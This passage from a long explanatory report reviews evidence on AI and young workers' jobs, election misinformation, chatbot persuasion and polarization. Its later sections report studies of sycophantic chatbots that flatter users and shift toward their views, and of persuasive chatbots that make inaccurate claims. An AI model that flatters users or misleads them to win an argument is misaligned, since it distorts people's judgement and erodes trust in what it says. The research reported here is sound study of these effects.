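The result is less certain for workers outside ADP's client firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data for a similar period. The two sources give close results in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health care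 and public administration, and some of the gap may come from revisions to the survey's population weights. The 19% figure therefore describes a large group of mostly bigger firms, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every young American in an exposed job.

### The case for remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers a different explanation. Jobs that AI could do are often jobs that people can do from home, and remote work may have made beginners less attractive to employers. A new employee takes up a senior colleague's time at first and becomes good at the job later. If supervision is harder and learning slower at home, firms have less reason to hire and train beginners. The paper's evidence includes a study in which software engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they sat near their colleagues.

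A study reported by Fortune (2026) found that the junior share of new hires had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post by the Harvard economist David Deming, notes that the share had already fallen by about 5 points when ChatGPT came out. Roughly half of the decline therefore happened before the public could use ChatGPT, its supposed cause.

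Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, built from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025. They gave each occupation one score for AI exposure and another for how easily people can do it remotely. The two scores had a correlation of 0.77. On its own, each score predicted that the junior share of hires would fall by around 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations that scored two standard deviations higher. When the economists put both scores into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

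Some occupations help to separate the effects of remote work and AI. Relative to other jobs, lawyers' work is better suited to remote working than to AI, while the opposite is true of receptionists' work. Deming notes that junior hiring fell more in occupations like law. Lambert and Schindler also matched firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with similar firms. The firms that had adopted remote work went on to hire relatively fewer juniors.

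When two measures overlap this much, an analysis can attribute the effect of the less accurate one to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to reverse their result. But their simulation covers only random errors. The scores might also be systematically wrong, because they measure what AI could do, and firms may use it for something else.

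Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a smaller junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. In their own employment comparison, accounting for remote work narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 18 to 15 points. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs among occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. One possible reason for the conflict is that they identify juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the position, so a 40-year-old career changer in an entry-level job counts as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

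Remote work seems to explain the early part of the decline well. It fits less well with a gap that kept widening until June 2026, years after firms had sent people home, although employers may have been slow to notice that beginners were learning less. Lambert and Schindler limit their claim to the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025, and they do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

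### Graduates who can't find work

OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that found companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers.

Fairlie and Wu reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 from the US household survey. They found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent college graduates, according to the summary in Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees. Since graduates work in occupations more exposed to AI, the institute takes this as a sign that AI isn't the main cause.

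These results are compatible with the payroll gap, because unemployment and employment in exposed occupations are different measures. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. The household survey also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so someone who has never had a job doesn't appear in any occupation. The survey's samples are small once researchers divide them by age and occupation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to repeat their analysis with the survey and found a lot of noise, which makes a modest effect easy to miss.

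*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), another study of the household survey, did find some change. It estimated that unemployment among graduates in more exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points. The number of employed graduates in those occupations also increased, while the numbers of non-graduates and workers under 30 fell. Hourly earnings rose for graduates but not for the under-30s. The workforce in exposed occupations seems to have become older and more educated, which differs from an overall decline and fits poorly with the idea that AI mostly threatens people with degrees.

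Broader measures give less reason for alarm. The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks AI's effect on the whole labour market, was among the groups that found no widespread employment decline in exposed jobs in 2025. Its Martha Gimbel thought any effects were confined to very specific groups and that a slowing economy was more likely than AI to be hurting young jobseekers (Fortune, 2025). Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and others described a labour market with little hiring and little firing, which is hard on people who don't yet have a job, with or without AI.

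### Evidence from other countries

Researchers in Denmark can ask people whether they use AI and link the answers to official employment records, so they don't need exposure scores. The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots saved users 3% of their time on average. It found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and ruled out effects larger than 1%.

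*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the newer edition, finds that workplaces have changed much more than pay. Most employers in exposed occupations have adopted chatbots in some form, workers report benefits, and many have new tasks such as checking AI output. The estimated effects on earnings and hours are still close to zero, both for individual workers and for workplaces. The paper also finds that people who adopt chatbots tend to move into better-paid occupations, but there are too few of them to raise average earnings.

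The workplace result matters because a firm that stopped hiring beginners should record fewer total hours, even if no existing employee lost any. But the Danish estimates end about two years after ChatGPT's release, and the American gap has grown since then. Danish employers may also hire or train young people differently from American ones.

Rost and Stephany describe mixed evidence elsewhere. Researchers in Sweden found declines among young workers in exposed occupations. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative relationship for workers aged 20 to 29, but it was not statistically significant once they accounted for remote work and the recession. They consider the recession the main cause. An International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies found that job advertisements fell in more exposed occupations relative to others after ChatGPT's release. Junior vacancies did not fall significantly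 more than senior ones, which fits poorly with the view that AI is mainly replacing beginners.

Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for more staff to do entry-level work. Half read about standardized tasks, and half read about tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, the second group was 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone. Both versions described the work as entry-level, so the difference came from the type of task.

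On average, the managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced people over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. But most expected no effect on either group, at least among firms whose revenue was neither steadily growing nor steadily shrinking. These are only predictions, and the survey did not ask how many jobs a firm would cut. Still, they count against the idea that firms will replace beginners with AI and hire more experienced people to supervise it.

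### Between using AI and producing more

AI spread among workers sooner than through firms' official operations. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, only 3.7% of firms said they used AI in September 2023, according to Employ America. The share is much higher now, but the bureau changed the question in November 2025, so part of any increase across that date may be due to the new wording. Surveys of US workers show far higher adoption, approaching 50% by 2025. An employee who uses a chatbot to edit an email counts as a user in a survey of workers, but the employer may reasonably answer that the business does not use AI.

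More use of AI does not translate directly into more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases. Rothschild and his co-authors would expect releases to lag, because deciding what to build and checking that the parts work together can still take as long as before.

The gap between activity and releases matters when interpreting the employment figures, because a firm whose output has barely grown has not shown that it can manage with fewer people. It might still hire less, either because managers expect AI to improve or because entry-level tasks have disappeared, even if whole projects take as long as before. In a 2026 survey by NACE, an American association for graduate recruitment, slightly more than half of employers had discussed substituting AI for some tasks that entry-level workers used to do, but only just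 over a quarter said AI had reduced the need for such tasks.

### Telling automation from displacement

Steady employment today is consistent with both ordinary automation and the first phase of Leicht's account, in which general displacement comes later. Several other observations could distinguish between the two.

| What general displacement would bring | What economists have seen |
|---|---|
| Total employment falls while output grows | Not seen in the United States |
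| Unemployment rises faster for exposed workers | Dominski and Lee found a rise among exposed graduates, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase among recent graduates |
| Experienced workers fall behind too | Mostly not, but in occupations with few graduates Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap up to age 30 |
| Firms dismiss exposed workers as well as hiring fewer | Not in the payroll data, though a California study found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates |
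| People who miss out on exposed jobs can't find others | Only weak signs, since growth in less exposed jobs has offset most of the loss for ages 22 to 25 |
| Pay falls across exposed work | Mixed |
| Agents need less and less human help in whole fields | No good measure yet |

Pay deserves more attention, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can collapse without any unemployment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and stock, which make up a larger share of income in the most exposed jobs. Lambert and Schindler report an estimate by Azar and colleagues that average wages in exposed firms fell by 4.5% and starting wages for junior positions by 6.3%. Until someone reconciles these findings, it is too early to say that only hiring has changed.

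The timing of job losses and gains also makes the evidence hard to interpret. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses from a new technology show up before job creation, because the losses happen in existing firms while many of the new jobs come from firms that don't exist yet. It examines 84 American industries between 1978 and 1998, counting employment in established and new firms separately. On this view, ordinary automation should begin with a few bad years in exposed occupations. The ADP study's main sample contains only firms that existed throughout the period. The results are similar when firms can enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few very small clients, where new kinds of work might start.

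The next change to watch for is probably a gap among experienced workers, since neither remote work nor a shortage of entry-level openings would easily explain why people with ten years in a job were losing it. A recession would make even that hard to interpret, because job losses from automation tend to cluster in downturns, as the AI Frontiers roadmap pointed out. In Rost and Stephany's survey of German firms, 41.9% of those with steadily falling revenue expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of those in the middle group.

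## What AI has done to misinformation and persuasion so far

AI has made false political material cheaper to produce, and in experiments chatbots change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. There is still no good evidence that AI has decided an election. These findings are compatible because they concern different things: how much false content people produce, how many people see it, how many of them believe it, and how many act on it.

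A large number of fake videos is weak evidence that many people watched them, wide viewing is weak evidence that people believed them, and widespread belief is weak evidence that votes changed. A thousand fake videos could go unwatched, and ten million people could watch one and all recognize it as a joke. Someone who believes a fake about a candidate may have planned to vote for the opponent anyway.

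### Fakes in real campaigns

Reviews of the 2024 elections found less AI-made deception than many had feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined AI-made political content from around the world. Half of the cases showed no intent to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during that year's major elections. That figure excludes fakes the fact-checkers missed, but they would have had to miss a great many for AI to be the main source of misinformation.

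American campaigns used AI far more in the midterm elections of November 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted at least 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by early September, up from 33 in May, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By October it had found 220 ads, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026). KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports a post-election estimate of at least $187 million, more than 90% of it supporting Republicans. The true total is probably higher. The federal government and many states don't require labels, so the project catches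 obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses, co-director Michael Franz explains in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*.

These totals measure spending on AI-made ads, only some of which are misinformation. One ad showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed plotting inside a Trojan horse with Bernie Sanders and two other politicians in Greek armour, which few people would mistake for news footage. Another showed El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America", which a hurried viewer might have believed. The spending is also a rough guide to exposure, since much of an advertising budget usually goes on airtime, but there is no comparable figure for how many viewers thought an invented scene was real.

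No one has published a measurement of the ads' effect on votes either. The strategists KPBS quotes thought the ads had done little. Many of the candidates the ads supported lost, but the ads may still have won them votes. In Texas, an ad supporting Ken Paxton showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton beat Cornyn in the Republican primary. Paxton's side then made several deepfakes of the Democrat James Talarico, and Paxton lost to him. Neither result shows how many votes the ads changed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar voters, some of whom saw an ad and some of whom didn't.

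Covert operations are harder to count because the people running them hide them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one that OpenAI reported in October 2026. According to OpenAI, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. Stories in these outlets are worse than posts on an unknown website because the outlets already have readers who trust them. But the number of stories doesn't measure how many people read them, and a story in a small paper may have had very few readers.

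Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about elections, but most couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. A voter will therefore probably get a sounder answer when asking about rigged voting machines than when uploading a suspicious clip.

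### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The evidence about belief is much better, because researchers can randomly assign who talks to a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models that researchers had told which position to argue for, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion, on a scale of 0 to 100, between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

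Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Later training made a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, level with an unmodified GPT-4o. A rule that covered only the largest models would therefore miss some very persuasive ones.

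Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, though many people have worried that AI would tailor its arguments to each person. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values had a smaller effect than either instruction.

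In two American studies, Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found little benefit from tailoring (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). But their interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, whereas in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. A difference may have been easier to detect with the British samples, or the Americans may have had firmer views on the controversial issues chosen for their studies.

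The emphasis on facts made the chatbots less accurate. Across the British experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

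The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The explanation David Rand, one of the senior researchers, gives in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* is that a chatbot that needs a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

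A chatbot that shifts someone's opinion by ten points might still be no more persuasive than a good human campaigner. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The first three used the same kind of opinion scale and ten British policy questions. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI.

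The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The "selected" members of the public had placed in roughly the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

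| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any stage. Their average rose by about a point, which could have been due to chance.

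Slowing the AI down did close the gap. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it did just as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in each conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage therefore appears to come from how much material it can deliver, with little sign that it understands its audience better than a champion debater does.

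Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. The accuracy of a persuasive chatbot therefore depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs it.

This is a narrow capability boundary, since AI has passed the best people tested at one skill. AI did not need to be generally superior to people to cross it, and no abrupt political change seems to have followed. The result also applies only to typed conversations between strangers. The debaters might have done better face to face, and they lacked the trust that a friend or family doctor starts with.

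When the researchers asked participants for their opinions again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, most of the effect had faded. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A lasting shift of nearly two points from one short chat is still notable, but anyone hoping to influence an election this way would do better to hold the conversations close to the vote or repeat them.

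### Real candidates and voters

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy question, which they often know little about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and assigned each a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

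*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on a study of chatbot persuasion, reports that three rounds of messages with a chatbot raised support for its candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots had more influence when they discussed policy than personality, and more influence on people who opposed the candidate than on those who already supported them.

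Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants. Chatbots arguing for the candidate a participant favoured less moved opinions by roughly 10 points. In Massachusetts, chatbots discussing a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs also had double-digit effects. The effect was smaller for Harris and Trump, probably because Americans had heard so much about them by late summer that six more minutes of conversation could add little. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

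Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is indirect because the chatbot results are shifts in support for a candidate on a 100-point scale. A voter who warms to Trump from 10 to 13 has moved three points and will still vote for Harris. Science News reports that the chatbots seldom moved people enough to change how they planned to vote. Chatbots might matter more to undecided voters.

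### From opinions to actions

Researchers can measure some actions directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

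Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had practically no correlation with the effect on signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions shifted mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An AI campaign could therefore raise turnout or donations among its own side while changing few minds, and a study that measured only opinions would miss that effect.

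Donations show a similar effect. In the last of the experiments with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

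Signing a petition takes little effort, giving away part of a small bonus costs little, and people made both choices right after the conversation. A vote may come weeks later, after the voter has heard from the other side. These results are evidence that chatbots change more than what people say in surveys, but they don't measure the effect on votes.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

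The same abilities can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A version of GPT-4 then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Across 2,190 participants, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

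This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would do little to change them. Perhaps believers rarely meet anyone who knows their theory well enough to answer it. A friend who doubts the official account of the September 11 attacks may bring up the temperature at which steel weakens, and few people can respond to that on the spot.

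Boissin and colleagues (2025) later found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines. Some of the original researchers also worked on that study, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

Costello and colleagues then tested whether a chatbot could also increase belief in conspiracy theories, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Among people who were unsure about a theory, GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, but someone running a chatbot to spread a conspiracy theory won't give it that instruction.

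### How far attention limits the harm

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that the internet already held far more false content than anyone could read, and that a small minority who strongly wanted it did most of the reading. Adding more would do little unless demand rose too. Better fakes would also matter less than people expected, because crude ones already worked on those who wanted to believe them. Personalized messages would have modest effects and would still have to reach their targets.

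Their argument about supply has held up fairly well. Spending on AI-made ads in the United States rose more than a thousandfold between the 2024 and 2026 election cycles, with no demonstrated effect on the results. The experiments also support their doubts about tailoring. The Iranian operation is harder to reconcile with their argument, because someone reading a local news site may come across a fabricated story without looking for one.

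The persuasion experiments challenge a different part of the argument. They show that AI can change minds when people pay attention, but not how often people will pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this limit and note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. Their participants were paid volunteers, and few people outside a study would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot.

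The effect of AI persuasion on an electorate depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. In a rough calculation, if 2% of voters had a conversation like the ones in the debater experiments and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion across all voters would move by about a quarter of a point. With 30% of voters, it would move by nearly 4 points. If the conversations had taken place ten months earlier and their effects had faded as they did in the study, the shift would be less than 0.6 points even with 30%. Rival campaigns using the same tools would also cancel some of each other's influence.

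None of these results is a firm upper limit, however, because people may talk to the same chatbot every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. People may also be more guarded when they expect a chatbot to try to persuade them than when they ask it about something else. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, suggested to Science News that a chatbot asked about a dish for dinner might mention that it is Kamala Harris's favourite.

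Chatbots also already have an audience for politics. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by The Standard, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. The demand that Simon, Altay and Mercier thought was missing could therefore come from people asking ordinary questions, without looking for misinformation. If one company's model leaned towards a candidate, its rivals might have no comparable way to reply, because the same voters might never ask a second chatbot.

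## What AI has done to social division so far

There is no good evidence yet that generative AI has made any country more divided. In short experiments, chatbots that agree with people leave them surer of themselves than chatbots that challenge them. Ordinary chatbots seem to divide people much less, and in some tests they bring people closer together.

"Division" can mean several things, and each needs its own measure. Attitude extremity is how far someone's view lies from the middle of a scale. Affective polarization is hostility between political camps, which researchers measure by asking people how they feel about the other side or by scoring the tone of what they write. Trust and loneliness are separate from both. Two neighbours could come to disagree more about immigration while becoming more polite to each other, and people in a country could become lonelier without any change in its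 politics.

Because people also use "AI" to mean the systems that rank social media posts, they can easily blame chatbots for the effects of ranking. A ranking system chooses which posts someone sees, while a chatbot writes a new answer for one reader. Chatbots can't have caused a rise in hostility before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but ranked feeds could have, since they are much older. The effects of the two have been harder to separate since then, because people post chatbot text on ranked feeds.

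### Chatbots that agree with their users

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had instructions to change people's minds. Without such instructions, chatbots tend to tell users they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

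Cheng and her co-authors then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, and 50% did after an approving one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its influence.

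These experiments can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone received either approval or disapproval. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results also may not extend to political hostility, since refusing to apologize to a flatmate is quite different from hating the other party.

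Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied politics directly. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that their first experiment had 1,083 American participants. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their views, some with one told to question them, and some with GPT-4o with its default behavior. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment switched to abortion, immigration and health care, and the third used models from three companies.

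Rathje and his co-authors found that affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while questioning ones did the opposite. People saw the affirming chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased, and they preferred to talk to the affirming one. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the unmodified chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. The findings therefore show what a company could do to people's opinions by making its chatbot more agreeable, but not that the chatbots people already use are doing it.

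Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. If chatbots hardened people's views, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

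The ordinary chatbot brought people's views closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but the opposing arguments still seem to have been useful. People who had talked to it were also more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version removed much of the benefit but left people no further apart than if they had decided alone. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

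The three sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because they address different questions. An approving chatbot makes people more sure of themselves than a disapproving one does, but an ordinary chatbot could still leave them less extreme than no advice would, provided it mentions a few things they hadn't considered. The choice of comparison may also explain why Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People may like agreement up to a point that ordinary models have already reached.

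One experiment did find a problem with a chatbot's default behavior. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Seeing 8, 10, 12 will make that person more confident without testing the guess, whereas 3, 7, 20 would show that the guess is too narrow. The default chatbot behaved much like one told to supply confirming examples, and its users became slightly more confident over three rounds. A person who asks a chatbot for evidence that a political hunch is right might also become more confident, even if the chatbot doesn't flatter them or say anything false.

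All of these studies observed people for a few conversations at most. Someone who consults a chatbot every day for years might harden in their views, or might get used to hearing counterarguments. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moderated their views more than others did, which is mildly reassuring. But they chose to use it often, and may have differed from the others to begin with.

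### Different facts for different people

A second worry is that chatbots will give people on the left and right different accounts of the same events, so that the conclusion itself would depend on who was asking. In the experiments on political persuasion, by contrast, the researchers fixed the conclusion in advance and found that tailoring the argument to the listener added little persuasive power.

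*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Another language model played five political characters, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, in three tones of voice. The characters never stated their ideology, but the chatbots still recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the character's original opinion.

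The last figure probably overstates what happens to ordinary users. The researchers told each character to win the chatbot over, and to stop only when the character had succeeded or decided it couldn't. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe doesn't apply that pressure. The differences in sources and confidence are more worrying, because users can't notice them without seeing someone else's conversation.

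*AI Pandering* measures what chatbots supply to simulated users, so it can't show whether people's beliefs change. Two experiments with people suggest that a chatbot's choice of facts affects their attitudes. In the third experiment by Rathje and his co-authors, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's attitudes, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) similarly found that slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, a policy that many Americans know little about, and that a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. A company that made its chatbot less flattering but didn't change which facts it selects might therefore lose some customers without reducing polarization much.

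Nobody has yet shown that Democrats and Republicans who use chatbots disagree more about facts than those who don't. To show this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record both the chatbot answers they received and what they came to believe.

### Helping groups find common ground

Costello and colleagues found that chatbots can also talk people out of conspiracy theories. AI can help groups agree, too. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator that collects each participant's written opinion on a social or political question, drafts a statement the whole group might accept, and revises it after the participants criticize it.

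The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process. Division did not fall when participants only shared their opinions with each other, so the improvement seems to come from the drafting and revision.

The mediator's task suits a language model well. A human mediator has to read all the conflicting opinions, remember the minority's objections and find wording that includes them. A model can do this in seconds and start again without getting tired or offended. Unlike the chatbots in the sycophancy studies, a model acting as mediator also has to satisfy several people who disagree, so it can't succeed by flattering one of them.

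People can agree on a statement without liking or trusting each other more. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational parts of deliberation. The concern is reasonable, because people who work out a compromise themselves may learn that their opponents are decent, and they could miss that if a machine wrote the compromise for them. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas in a real dispute over where to build a housing estate, the angriest residents might refuse to use the system at all. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that there has been much speculation about such tools and relatively little testing.

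### Trust and withdrawal from other people

The evidence about trust and loneliness is mostly about what people fear. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that eight in ten American voters in early 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI was eroding trust in what they see and hear in the news and on social media. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025) describes a Pew study in which half of Americans expected AI to make it harder to form meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected it to help.

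Cheng and her co-authors cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to AI instead of people for serious conversations, and nearly half of adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it. The figures show that habits have changed, but not what the conversations with AI replaced. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a problem at school might otherwise have told a friend or no one.

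### What happened on Reddit

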